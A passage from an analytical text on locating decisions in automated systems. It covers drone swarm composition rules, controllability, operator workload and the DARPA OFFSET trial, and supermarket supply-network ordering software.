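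Drones that follow purely local rules don't need to send messages about survivors. For example, each drone might circle any warm shape it takes for a person, and join any two drones it sees circling. The rescue team climbs to any spot where all five have gathered, so the gathering itself serves as the alert. A human can choose the rules and the search area beforehand. Verbruggen lists four ways to influence the swarm during the flight: switching it to another prepared behaviour, changing a parameter such as the distance between drones, steering one member, and altering the surroundings, for instance with a virtual beacon that attracts drones. Repeating an order to regroup can scatter a half-scattered swarm further, so the operator may do better to wait.

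A single swarm may use several of these architectures at once. UNIDIR gives the example of a swarm that shares data by consensus but follows a leader along its route, so an analyst has to identify the architecture for each decision separately. The human's orders usually cover only some of those decisions. *Fluidic Body* (2026) observes that in existing methods, operators mostly specify a place for the swarm to reach or a shape for it to hold. On the hillside, a person picks the slope and the drones judge what is lying on it.

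### Five readings and one rule

The *composition rule* determines how the judgements of many machines become one group action. Suppose each of the five drones recognises a survivor with probability 0.9 and mistakes something else for a survivor with probability 0.05. All five look at every warm spot, and their errors are independent.

If the alert requires all five, the swarm detects a survivor with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59. It raises a false alarm with probability 0.05⁵, or about three in ten million. If three of the five are enough, the cases of exactly three, exactly four and all five add up:

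10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.991

The same sum, with 0.05 and 0.95 in place of 0.9 and 0.1, gives a false alarm probability of 0.0012. The last two columns of the table apply each rule to a hillside with 1,000 warm spots, of which 10 are people and 990 are sheep, engines and sunlit rocks.

| Rule for the alert | Detection | False alarm | People found, of 10 | False alerts, of 990 |
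|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 0.59 | 0.0000003 | 5.9 | 0.0003 |
| Three of five | 0.991 | 0.0012 | 9.9 | 1.1 |
| Two of five | 0.9995 | 0.023 | 10.0 | 22 |
| Any one | 0.99999 | 0.226 | 10.0 | 224 |
| Follow one leader | 0.9 | 0.05 | 9.0 | 50 |

Every row uses the same cameras and image model. Switching from "all five" to "three of five" saves four people on this hillside and requires changing only one number in a settings file. If two drones report a person and three don't, the rescue team climbs the hill if the rule is two of five, but not if it is three of five. Like the manager with the 20 percent rule, whoever chose the number made part of every later decision.

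The rule also determines which drones belong to the decision-making unit. Under the leader rule, the unit is one drone. Under three of five, it is all five drones together with the counting rule, because a single drone's vote matters only if the other four split evenly. For a real survivor, that happens with probability 6 × 0.9² × 0.1² = 0.049. Requiring unanimity gives every drone a veto, which matters whenever the other four all vote yes. For a real survivor, that happens with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.66. A single drone therefore has far more influence under unanimity than under three of five, even though unanimity sounds more collective.

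A human who reviews the alerts depends on what the machines pass along, like a supervisor who approves landings from the vendor's list. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, warns of the same dependence when drone swarms help in disasters. With the all-five rule, about four in ten survivors never appear on the reviewer's screen, and even a reviewer with perfect judgement can't rescue them. Adding a reviewer also changes which rule is best. Twenty-two false alerts are a serious burden if each one sends a team up a mountain, but a person could look through 22 photographs in a few minutes, so the two-of-five rule becomes attractive.

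All these gains depend on the drones making independent errors, which is doubtful when they run the same image model. If a foil blanket hides a survivor's body heat from one thermal camera, it probably hides it from all of them. When the drones share all their errors, they always vote the same way, and every rule in the table gives a detection rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. If the five err together on a fifth of the spots and independently on the rest, the three-of-five rule gives 0.973 and 0.011, with false alarms about nine times as frequent as when all errors are independent. As the drones share more of their errors, the results depend less on the voting rule and more on how the image model was trained and who trained it.

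### Composition rules in Ukraine

*Whose Decision Was It?* (Oktenli, 2026), a July article for the Lieber Institute at West Point, describes three such patterns in the war in Ukraine. Early in the war, small Ukrainian teams came close to engaging only when a target met every member's own threshold. Large distributed operations succeed if enough drones get through. In Russian long-range strikes, a lead element coordinates and the rest follow, so an enemy who misleads the leader misleads them all. This is one author's analysis, and it relies on think tanks' descriptions of the fighting rather than on the drones' software.

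The first and last of these match the all-five and leader rows of the table. The pattern for large operations is harder to match to a row because counting the drones that got through measures success after the attack, whereas a quorum combines judgements before it. If each drone attacks on its own judgement, there is no group decision to attack. Five such drones with the error rates above, each looking at something that isn't a target, would make at least one wrong attack 23 percent of the time, as in the "any one" row. A commander who hears that "the group decides" might expect the safety of a vote but get a higher chance of a wrong attack than from a single drone.

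Oktenli's central claim is that engineers and commanders fix the rule, and the place of human judgement in it, before the swarm flies. If the design never called for a human decision, an investigator can't find one afterwards. This is correct for the hillside swarm but a little too strong for swarms whose operators can switch between prepared tactics, or "playbooks". Verbruggen expects playbooks to be the most common way of controlling swarms in battle. An operator who changes the play in mid-flight may also change the composition rule. Even then, the operator can choose only from the prepared tactics, and Verbruggen objects that these reflect the designers' intentions rather than the operator's.

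Logs can show which rule ran and which drones agreed, but Oktenli warns that an enemy who slowly corrupts the swarm's picture of its surroundings leaves records that look orderly. Shared errors on the hillside would have the same effect, because five drones that agree leave the same log whether they are right or wrong.

### Steering a swarm from outside

Someone who didn't set the rule may still be able to steer the swarm in flight. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, asked how many members of a network an outsider has to drive directly to steer the rest. A network is *controllable* if outside signals can bring it from any state to any other in a finite time. *Structural controllability* can be checked using only a map of who influences whom. If it holds, the network is controllable for almost all strengths of those influences.

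To find the number, draw an arrow from one drone to another wherever the first influences the second. Then pick as many arrows as possible, with the restriction that no two may start at the same drone and no two may end at the same drone. Every drone that no picked arrow points to needs an outside signal of its own. With N drones and at most M such arrows, the number of signals is

N − M, or 1 if that comes to zero.

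In a chain of ten drones, where each influences only the next, all nine arrows qualify. Only the first drone has no arrow pointing to it, so one signal is enough. In a hub with nine leaves, all nine arrows start at the hub, so only one can be picked and 10 − 1 = 9 signals are needed. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015), a review by Liu and Barabási, explains why signalling only the hub is not enough. Suppose two followers copy the hub's changes of speed, and the first responds twice as strongly as the second. The second follower's change is always half the first's, so no signal to the hub can set the two speeds separately. Liu, Slotine and Barabási also found that the drones that need signals tend not to be the well-connected ones, so capturing the best-connected drone is a poor way to gain complete control.

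Some tasks don't require complete control, though. A rescuer who wants the whole swarm on the north slope doesn't need to place each drone independently, because a single signal to the hub can move all the followers together.

Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011), in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, objected within weeks that the count depends on a hidden assumption in the original model, that a member of the network keeps its state forever unless something else changes it. Most real things drift back towards a resting state, as a drone does when it returns to cruising speed after a gust. In the diagram, this adds an arrow from each drone to itself. Those arrows have different starts and different ends, so all of them qualify at once, and the formula then requires only one signal for any network. For the hub, one signal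 works because followers that settle at different rates respond differently to the same sequence of pushes, and a well-chosen sequence can use that difference to control them all.

Cowan and colleagues called it unreasonable to conclude that one signal is enough to run a real food web or power grid, and took that conclusion as evidence against using the method in this way. They thought it more useful to ask whether a system is *almost* uncontrollable. For example, if two follower drones from one production line settle at exactly the same rate, they fall into the small set of exceptions to the theorem, and the hub can't control them independently. If the rates differ very slightly, control is possible in theory but may need enormous or impossibly precise signals. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) distinguishes the number of independent signals from the number of members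 that receive them, and a single signal may still have to reach every drone in the swarm.

Even a reliable count wouldn't identify the decision-maker. Controllability means that a suitable signal exists, whether or not anyone knows it, has the information to choose it, or ever sends it. In the chain of ten, an outsider steers through the first drone, but influence runs only forwards, so the first drone learns nothing about what the tenth one is filming. The best drone to observe is therefore the tenth. The person who chose "three of five" may have no link to the swarm during the flight, but that choice still partly determines every alert.

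Shepherding also separates steering from deciding. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), players of a virtual-reality game moved a flock using a "sheepdog" agent. The flock members followed local rules and moved away from the dog, and players couldn't command any of them directly. A player can decide which field the flock enters, but the animals' own rules and positions determine which one goes through the gate first, and the player may never have thought about it.

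### Central command and broken links

Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026) mainly argue that a human can watch a swarm's decisions if they all pass through one place. Their paper, *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, is a comparison from the German Aerospace Center that favours central command for missions where failure could kill people. A central node can optimise across the whole swarm, its behaviour is easier to reproduce and check, and the operator can see the reasons for its choices. They argue that approving individual decisions is virtually impossible in a decentralised swarm, although operators can still set limits beforehand and review the results afterwards.

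The paper's abstract states that centralised designs with backup nodes and mesh networks outperform the alternatives on all metrics, but its table of ratings contradicts this. The table rates centralised swarms "high" for efficiency, predictability, human integration and adaptability, but only "medium" for fault tolerance and robust communication, even with the backups. Decentralised swarms get "high" for both. The ratings are qualitative summaries of other studies, so they can't show how large the differences are. They are decent evidence that centralised swarms are easier to oversee, but weak evidence that they cope better with damage.

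Central command needs information from the whole swarm, which a damaged network may be unable to deliver. *Zero-Shot Scalable Resilience in UAV Swarms* (2026) notes that central methods for reconnecting a fragmented swarm need a map of the whole swarm after the damage, which is hardest to collect when the swarm is badly fragmented and most needs repair. Jamming can't affect coordination in swarms that don't communicate at all, but these swarms coordinate less efficiently, according to *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (2026). Swarm size also matters. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a review of very small drones, reports that delays grow in proportion to the number of drones under central control but stay roughly constant in networks where drones communicate only with their neighbours.

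Horaira (2026), in *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims*, shows in simulation how a swarm can coordinate without a central controller. The drones have to form a shape, such as a star, from positions ranked by importance. Each drone claims a position and keeps renewing the claim, and neighbours copy one another's lists of claims. A claim that isn't renewed fades, like an ant's scent trail, so when a drone crashes, the others come to treat its position as free without any message reporting the loss. If two drones claim the same position, the one with the clearly stronger claim keeps it. If the claims are about equal, the closer drone wins, and ties go to the drone with the lower identity number.

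After a silent loss of half the drones, the remaining drones restored the picture in 96 to 100 percent of runs at normal difficulty. A central planner with perfect information was faster, but it didn't have to gather that information over the failing radio links, so the result doesn't show that a real planner would also be faster.

Who decides in Horaira's swarm depends on the choice being made. Two drones use a shared rule to settle which of them takes a position. The person who supplied the picture and its ranking settled which positions the swarm gives up when it is short of drones. Before the flight, an optimisation program tuned the controller's parameters towards a target that a human had chosen, so a machine also helped set the rules.

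Many practical designs would combine the two approaches. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich recommend fallback rules that let each drone act alone within broad limits if central command fails. While the link works, the dispatcher is the decision-making unit, and a human beside it can refuse the alert. If the link breaks, each drone decides using its stored rule, and the last human to influence the outcome is the one who wrote that rule. Anyone assessing human control over such a swarm needs to know how often the link breaks, as well as what the human can do while it works.

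### Whether emergent behaviour belongs to anyone

*Emergence* is complex group behaviour that arises from interactions among the members without being programmed into any one of them. *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (Hälterlein, 2025) traces how military planners took the idea from the sciences of complex systems. The usual example is an ant colony that finds the shortest route to food. No ant compares the routes, but ants on the shorter one complete their trips sooner, so their scent builds up faster there and attracts more ants.

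In *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet — But They Could* (2025), Bates and Quick imagine 500 drones that share one picture of a battle and divide the targets among themselves, one each. They call the group, rather than any drone in it, the primary actor. They had seen no such swarm when they wrote in August 2025, and Bates runs a company that sells software for building one. Verbruggen takes nearly the opposite view, that only the individual machines exist physically and the swarm is an abstraction that an operator can't command or program as such. Engineers typically get the group behaviour they want by making small changes to the individual machines' algorithms and watching what happens.

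Verbruggen is right about commands, but a unit can make a decision without being able to receive an order. No single drone in the imagined battle has enough information to decide how all the targets are divided, so the group is the deciding unit under the definition used here. This is no more mysterious than a vote among five drones, where the group decides and anyone with the five votes can work out the result on paper.

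Emergence is troubling because people can't easily foresee it. Hälterlein reports the view that an emergent system's behaviour can't simply be explained or predicted from what it did before, and Verbruggen adds that checking each machine's program doesn't validate the behaviour of the whole. But behaviour that nobody predicted still has causes. After a surprising flight, engineers could replay it in a simulator and change the drones' readings until the outcome changed. They would have to change several readings at once, because if four drones saw the survivor, no single drone's reading was necessary for the outcome.

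The local rules from the hillside show what such a replay might reveal. Each drone circles anything it takes for a person and joins any two others that are circling, and the team climbs when all five have gathered. Two mistaken drones are enough to draw in the other three, so the swarm follows the two-of-five rule and sends the team to 22 empty spots out of 990. From below, this looks like unanimity, which would have a false-alarm rate of three in ten million. Every drone works as specified, and the designer set the threshold for the whole swarm by writing the joining rule, probably without noticing.

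## Working out how many machines one person can supervise

Once an analyst has found the point in a fleet where a human could change a decision, they have to work out whether that human would have time to do so. Whether one person can supervise a hundred delivery drones depends on what supervising includes. Directing a hundred machines takes far less time than judging what each one does, and most published figures are about directing.

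### Fan-out

*Fan-out* is the number of machines one person can operate before performance falls below a set level. Olsen and Goodrich proposed a way to estimate it in 2003. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues adopted their method in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) when they designed a military swarm for a single operator. The estimate is based on *neglect time*, which is how long a machine can run unattended before its performance drops below the acceptable level, and *interaction time*, which is how long the operator then needs to deal with it.

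fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If a drone can fly alone for 70 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the fan-out is (70 + 10) / 10 = 8. The operator spends 10 seconds on each of the eight drones in turn and gets back to the first one just as its 70 seconds run out.

That figure is optimistic because it assumes that the drones are all alike, that they need attention one at a time, and that the operator loses nothing by switching between them. If the operator needs five seconds to work out what a drone has been doing, the interaction time becomes 15 seconds and the fan-out drops to 5.7.

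Early experiments happened to give similar numbers. In the early 2000s, Olsen and Wood studied people who sent simulated robots on a search and found a plateau at about eight robots, after which each extra robot added less and less. In 2009 Wang, Lewis and colleagues put the range at eight to twelve. These figures are now mostly of historical interest, because they come from operators who dealt with robots one by one. Becker, Ertel and McLurkin found no plateau in some tasks, and they report in *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) that Olsen and Wood themselves suspected the plateau depended heavily on the task.

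If the interaction time stayed fixed, a designer could raise the fan-out without limit by making the machines more independent, but it is likely to grow as the machines are left alone for longer. A drone that can fly alone for 990 seconds and needs 10 seconds of attention gives a fan-out of 100. But a supervisor who hasn't looked at a drone for a quarter of an hour has to find out where it is, what it is doing and why. If that takes a minute, the fan-out is only about 17. Long neglect can also leave the supervisor out of the loop in the psychological sense. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues, 2018) associates this risk with very autonomous swarms. The two durations in the formula therefore aren't independent, and a company that measures the interaction time on a fleet of ten can't safely assume it for a fleet of a hundred.

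### How effort grows with the fleet

*Command complexity* describes how the operator's effort changes as machines join the fleet. The effort can stay constant, grow in proportion to the number of machines, or grow faster than that. Lewis, Wang and Scerri, who introduced the idea in 2006, illustrated the last case with two robots that push a box by its corners. The operator has to keep switching between them to hold the box straight, and so must manage each robot's effect on the other as well as the robots themselves.

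The table shows what this means if every action takes the operator 10 seconds. The last row is an extreme case, in which the operator has to coordinate each pair of machines.

| What the operator does | 10 machines | 100 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Gives one command to the whole group | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Gives each machine its own command | 100 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Coordinates every pair | 7.5 minutes | 13 hours 45 minutes |

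Large swarms are practical only near the top row. Meyer, Prabhakar and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems*, built an interface that stays there. The operator shades a map to show which areas to search and which to avoid. Every robot receives the same drawing and plans its own path, so that the time the swarm spends in each area matches the shading. The drawing is the same for five robots as for fifty, and it still works if some break down. Meyer and colleagues tested the interface with up to 50 robots in simulation and fewer in the field.

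Becker and colleagues went further, to 500 simulated robots, in an online game whose players moved every robot in the same direction with one command. When the players had to push an object through a maze, they were fastest with about 130 robots. In another version, Becker and colleagues varied what the players could see. They expected people to do worse with less information, but players who saw only the swarm's average position and its spread finished sooner than players who saw every robot. Test players had found 100 separate robots overwhelming. (The results include only games that players completed, so they don't show how many people gave up.)

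A summary display works well for steering a swarm but poorly for checking on its members. The supervisor could not learn about drone 47 and the garden from the delivery fleet's average position. Similarly, the person who shades the map decides where the swarm searches, while the software on each robot decides which robot goes where and when. The human's effort stays constant because they no longer make those smaller decisions.

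### When it is better to wait

Fan-out is based on the idea that a machine can tolerate neglect for a while. But a swarm may do better when left alone, because it can respond badly to a new order while it is still carrying out the last one. For example, a half-scattered swarm can scatter further when its operator repeats the order to regroup. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues named this effect *neglect benevolence* in 2012.

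Waiting to send an order can help, even with a single drone. Suppose a drone is flying from a starting line to a mark 100 metres away, under a common type of control rule that sets its speed at a tenth of the remaining distance per second. Just after the start, the supervisor decides that 80 metres would be better. If the new order goes out at once, the drone slows down as it approaches 80 metres and takes about 44 seconds to get within a metre of the mark. If the supervisor waits 16 seconds, the drone flies faster all the way because it is still heading for 100 metres. It reaches the 80-metre mark just as the new order arrives, and stops there.

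The best moment to redirect drones is much harder to guess when there are many of them and they influence one another. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (2015), Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues asked people to choose when to redirect a simulated swarm. The participants learned to come close to the best time, and they did better when a display showed the swarm's progress towards agreement.

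Neglect benevolence matters when steering a swarm towards a goal, but it gives no reason to delay when a drone is about to land on someone. It also makes oversight harder to audit, because the log looks the same whether a supervisor who did nothing for 16 seconds was distracted or waiting for the right moment.

### The approval budget

If a human has to approve the machines' actions, the limit on fleet size is easy to calculate. Suppose that after the complaint about the garden, the delivery company requires approval for every unplanned landing, detour and low pass. Each drone sends six requests an hour, and the supervisor spends 20 seconds on each. One drone then uses 6 × 20 = 120 seconds of the supervisor's hour, so the hour is full at

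3,600 / 120 = 30 drones.

The fan-out formula gives the same answer, with a neglect time of 580 seconds and an interaction time of 20.

No company should plan to use the whole budget, because requests don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of 10 seconds with 15 drones, 90 seconds with 27, and almost five minutes with 29. A 90-second wait is too long for a drone that has ten seconds to choose a landing site. Real requests also tend to come in bunches, since a headwind drains all the drones' batteries at the same time.

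A fleet of 100 drones sends 600 requests an hour, which take 200 minutes to handle. The company could hire at least three more supervisors. If it keeps only one, it has to group the requests, delegate some of them to software, or let the supervisor approve them without checking them properly.

Grouping works if the software packs the 600 requests into 180 batches of three or four, and each batch gets 20 seconds. If the garden landing is in a batch with three harmless detours, the supervisor decides only whether to approve or refuse all four together. The onboard software still chooses the garden over the car park, and the program that forms the batches now has some influence over which requests are approved.

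Under delegation, software answers 420 of the requests and passes 180 to the supervisor, following a rule that somebody has to write. A natural rule is to pass on only those landings where the image model is less than 95 percent confident. If the model was at least 95 percent confident that the fenced lawn was clear ground, the supervisor would never see that request. For the 420 requests, the decision-making unit is the software with its stored rule, and whoever chose the 95 percent threshold is in the manager's position.

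If the supervisor approves requests with little scrutiny, each gets six seconds, and the company can report that a human approved all 600 actions. But if six seconds is too short to open the camera feed, the supervisor has only the machine's recommendation to go on, so the recommendation determines the outcome. Companies can end up with this arrangement without choosing it, because automation bias already inclines people to follow a machine's advice.

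### Two limits from theory

The approval budget depends on details such as the 20 seconds. Two older results set limits that better screens or quicker supervisors can't remove.

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published the *law of requisite variety* in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He used "variety" to mean the number of different states something can be in. Suppose a controller faces D different disturbances and has R different responses, and no single response turns two disturbances into the same outcome. Then at least D/R different outcomes remain possible, however well the controller chooses. For example, a controller that aims for one outcome but has only three responses to 12 disturbances will be left with at least four.

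Suppose each of the 100 drones in the fleet needs one of four responses at a given moment: carry on, wait, turn back or land. If their situations are unrelated, there are 4¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, and it takes 200 bits to specify the right one. A supervisor who picks from a menu of 16 fleet-wide commands supplies four bits. The machines have to supply the other 196, or some drones will get the wrong response. So the supervisor can't have determined what each drone did, whatever is written in the company's procedures.

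The number 196 depends entirely on the assumption that the drones' situations are unrelated. If a storm means all 100 drones should land, one command is enough. The law is therefore least restrictive when one cause affects the whole fleet and most restrictive when each drone has its own problem.

The second limit, the *data-rate theorem*, applies to unstable processes, in which errors grow unless something corrects them. Suppose a drone's distance from its course doubles every second. A controller that knows this distance to within a metre will know it only to within two metres a second later. One bit of new information, which could be whether the drone is in the left or right half of that range, brings the uncertainty back to a metre. With less than one bit a second, the uncertainty grows without limit and no controller can keep the drone on course. In the general form that Nair and Evans,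 and separately Tatikonda and Mitter, published in 2004, a linear process needs a flow of information greater than

Σ log₂ |λᵢ| bits per step,

where each λᵢ is the factor by which one kind of error grows in a step, and the sum covers only the errors that grow. For the drone, λ is 2 and the minimum is one bit. A hundred such drones, drifting independently, need more than 100 bits a second.

Zheng and Meister (2025), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. A fast typist, for example, writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and each character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. They get similar figures for other tasks, including memory contests and video games.

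At 10 bits a second, one person could stabilise fewer than ten drones whose errors double every second. If the errors double every minute, each drone needs only a sixtieth of a bit per second, and the limit rises to about 600. A realistic fleet would be smaller, because the calculation ignores delays and assumes that every bit goes exactly where it is needed. The calculation explains why designers give the fast control loops to autopilots and leave people the slow ones.

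Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025) that the estimate omits the fast and mostly unconscious control of the body, such as keeping one's balance or handling an object. The figure also depends on what one counts. A typist's fingers follow detailed paths through the air, but the estimate counts only which keys they hit.

The objection seems right for someone who flies a drone by hand, but it matters less for someone who approves landings, because deciding whether a lawn is safe is slow and deliberate. In that job, the screen also limits the flow of information more than the person does. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so 180 answers an hour carry at most 0.05 bits a second, a two-hundredth of what Zheng and Meister think a person can manage. If the supervisor approves 99 percent of requests, the answers carry about 15 bits an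 hour.

### The OFFSET trial

The best field evidence comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In its final exercise, in November 2021, two teams sent swarms of small drones and ground robots through a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. Each team had one person at a time commanding its swarm, except in a last shift when one team tried two. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied that team's two swarm commanders in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* and concluded that a single human can.

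The commander wore a virtual-reality headset in a room with no view of the swarm and saw the town as a three-dimensional model. The team had written a mission plan in advance, and the commander released it in stages. The commander also issued *tactics* outside the plan, such as surveying a building, and usually let a dispatcher program pick suitable vehicles nearby. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback, who selects a play and adjusts it slightly. On November 16, the opening plan contained eight tactics, and 74 physical vehicles deployed within 35 minutes. Later that morning, the commander issued one tactic meant to occupy nearly sixty vehicles.

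Adams and colleagues collected data in 12 shifts. Every five seconds, an algorithm estimated the commander's workload on a scale from 0 to 100, mainly from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. Scores of 60 or more counted as overload. They report overload in 3.2 percent of 12,181 usable estimates, although their count of 377 overload estimates works out at 3.1 percent. None of the estimates showed underload.

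These numbers are less reliable than they look. Vision was probably the most heavily used sense, but the headset had no eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload using an average from a model of one person supervising a single aircraft. That estimate would not have risen when a commander was searching frantically. The noise meter also kept failing, and they replaced the missing readings with random values based on the good ones. Other errors made the workload look too high, because stress speeds up the heart and made the commanders' physical effort seem greater than it was. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had been on the project since 2017, so a newly trained operator might well have found the work harder.

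The overall percentage also doesn't show when the overload happened. Overload took up 16 percent of the first 35 minutes on November 16, when important visitors were watching. After a large launch, many vehicles usually block one another, and the commander would normally wait for them to sort themselves out. With the visitors watching, the commander started to intervene earlier, which added to the load. The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds and came the next day, when the radio network kept failing. That is short compared with a two-hour shift, but long enough to fit 25 of drone 47's ten-second cancellation windows.

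The commanders' accounts agree well with the idea of command complexity. One commander felt "red lined" when the dispatcher could not be trusted to choose vehicles. The swarm included both simulated and real drones, and the dispatcher would assign either kind. When instructions came to launch only simulated drones, the commander had to pick them out individually, knowing that a mistake might endanger the safety crew outside. The effort then grew with the number of vehicles and left no attention for anything else. The commander also recalled "flying blind" at another time, when the team went on issuing orders although the position data were at least half a minute out of date.

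In the last shift, the two commanders divided the town between them. One said this lowered the workload. The other found it higher, partly because of the extra talking and partly because it was hard to tell whose orders had caused an event near the boundary. A company that hires more supervisors to stay within its approval budget may run into the same difficulty.

The trial is good evidence that a trained person can direct about a hundred robots by choosing what groups of them should do, but it doesn't show that the person judged what each robot did, because a swarm can complete its mission without anyone doing that. Printed tags stood in for enemies, civilians and explosives. A robot's camera read the tag, and a look-up table identified the object and triggered the required response. In a real town, a person or machine would have to tell a fighter from a resident, which is much harder than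 reading a tag, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that recognition errors might increase the workload. The commander also couldn't easily have checked what a robot had found. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises, but it was of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor and the robots often lost contact, and inside buildings there was no connection at all.

The phrase "a single human" also leaves out many people. Crews changed batteries and watched for accidents, and the team leader sometimes told the commander what to do next. Taranta and colleagues, who belonged to the other team, report that one user controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. They also describe five human roles. A swarm commander set the objectives and changed the plan, an operator turned the plan into tactics, an engineer watched the network and the robots' condition, and a field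 officer and support staff handled everything on site. The team divided the work this way after finding out how much responsibility one person could carry without being overloaded. The ratio of 174 to 1 therefore counts the operator but not the commander who decided what the swarm was for.

### Newer ways of giving commands

Recent work tries to shorten the interaction time by making commands more natural. In *Fluidic Body*, a virtual-reality study from November 2026, 17 people steered a swarm with one hand. An open hand made the swarm loose enough to flow around obstacles, and a closed hand packed it together to push an object. Participants finished faster, reported a lower workload and felt more in control than with an existing method. However, that method was a weak comparison because it kept the swarm's behaviour fixed, and no fixed behaviour suited both halves of the task. The study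 also didn't test how large a swarm one person could handle. The new method may be most interesting because it uses the fast control of the hand, which Sauerbrei and Pruszynski think the 10-bit estimate omits.

In January 2026 the US military launched a competition with up to $100 million in awards for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that turns a commander's spoken, written or touch instructions into orders for a mixed fleet. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) quotes Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who wants people to command in plain language and calls the human "the ethical decision maker". Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reported on November 19 that the programme had moved forward and that the results would become public when the competition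 ended. The announcement included no fleet sizes or workload measurements, so it doesn't yet add to the evidence from Fort Campbell.

The orders the military has in mind show where some decisions would be made. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* quotes an example from the guidance for companies, an order for vehicles to hold position, save their batteries and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". A person can give that order in a few seconds to five vehicles or five hundred. The speaker decides where the line is and that a threat matters, but the software determines what counts as a threat and whether one has crossed, unless a human checks. The guidance allows for connections failing at times, and requires the software to show operators realistically what they can reach, so that they don't form "false assumptions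 of control".

Descriptions of such systems can be ambiguous even when the fleet is small. The day after the competition opened, the Pentagon released a video of a test in which one drone led three others against three mock tanks. The narrator said that the leading drone would identify what to hit. Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI.

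## Finding who decides in an automated supply network

A *supply network* consists of firms, warehouses and carriers linked by orders and deliveries. The drone company can change almost every rule in its fleet, but most of the rules that affect a firm in a supply network are controlled by others. Software now sets many of the orders, and a single order may pass through several firms' programs before any goods reach a shelf.

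### One order for oat milk

Suppose a supermarket chain's software orders oat milk for one of its shops every evening. Monday evening's order arrives on Wednesday morning, and the next one can't arrive before Thursday. So the cartons in the shop and on the way on Monday evening have to cover sales on Tuesday and Wednesday.

The software averages the last ten days' sales and forecasts 40 cartons a day, or 80 for the two days. Daily sales vary with a standard deviation of 10, so it adds a *safety stock*, an extra amount in case sales turn out higher than forecast. The chain wants a 95 percent chance of not running out, which takes 1.65 standard deviations if sales follow a bell curve:

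target = 2 × 40 + 1.65 × 10 × √2 = 103 cartons

The shop has 22 cartons, and 36 more are due on Tuesday morning. It is 45 short of the target, so the software orders four cases of 12.

The supplier can fill only three-quarters of the day's orders, so its software cuts every customer's order by a quarter, which leaves the shop with three cases. Wednesday's truck is full, so the carrier's software moves the cases to Thursday. The shop opens on Wednesday with about 18 cartons and runs out in the early afternoon.

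| Step | What software settled | What people had set |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 40 cartons a day | The ten-day average (retailer) |
| Safety stock | 23 cartons | The 95 percent service level (retailer) |
| Reorder rule | Four cases | The two-day lead time and nightly ordering (retailer); the case size (supplier) |
| Supplier's response | Three cases | Equal cuts in a shortage (supplier) |
| Carrier | Delivery on Thursday | Whose goods wait when a truck is full (carrier) |

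As with drone 47, we can find who decided something by naming the alternative. The supplier's software decided that three cases would come instead of four, and the carrier's software decided that they would come on Thursday. The retailer's software ordered four cases rather than five, but that also depended on the person who set the service level at 95 percent. At 99 percent, the target would have been 113 cartons and the software would have ordered five cases. The person who chose the setting may never have heard of this shop, and the same setting may apply to thousands of other products.

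People make decisions at more points in a manual process than in an automated one. *Flowr* (2026), a paper on automating supermarket supply chains, describes a manual process in which staff work out each quantity from stock reports, forecasts and supplier catalogues, and category managers approve the purchase orders before they go out. Automation removes these steps but keeps the settings, so most of the remaining human decisions were made earlier, when people chose those settings.

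### Several owners

A supply network links companies with different goals, whereas a drone fleet usually has one owner and one overall goal. A supermarket wants full shelves and little money tied up in stock, its supplier wants steady production, and the carrier wants full trucks. No one has the authority to change the rules of all three.

Firms can't simply trust each other's messages, because their goals conflict. If the supermarket expects another shortage, it can order eight cases in the hope of getting six. *The Bullwhip Effect*, by Chen, Drezner and colleagues, describes this kind of gaming, which misleads the manufacturer about what customers want. The problem doesn't arise between a drone and its dispatch software, because they serve the same goal. Team theory assumes a common goal, so it may fit the supermarket's own systems but doesn't fit the whole network.

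Even a dominant company controls only part of its network. Amazon Science's *Solving some of the largest, most complex operations problems*, the company's own account, attributes about 60 percent of sales in Amazon's store to a programme for independent sellers. These sellers share Amazon's warehouses and transport, but decide for themselves what to sell, how much to send and what to charge. When space ran short during the pandemic, Amazon limited how much they could restock, but they still made their own choices within those limits.

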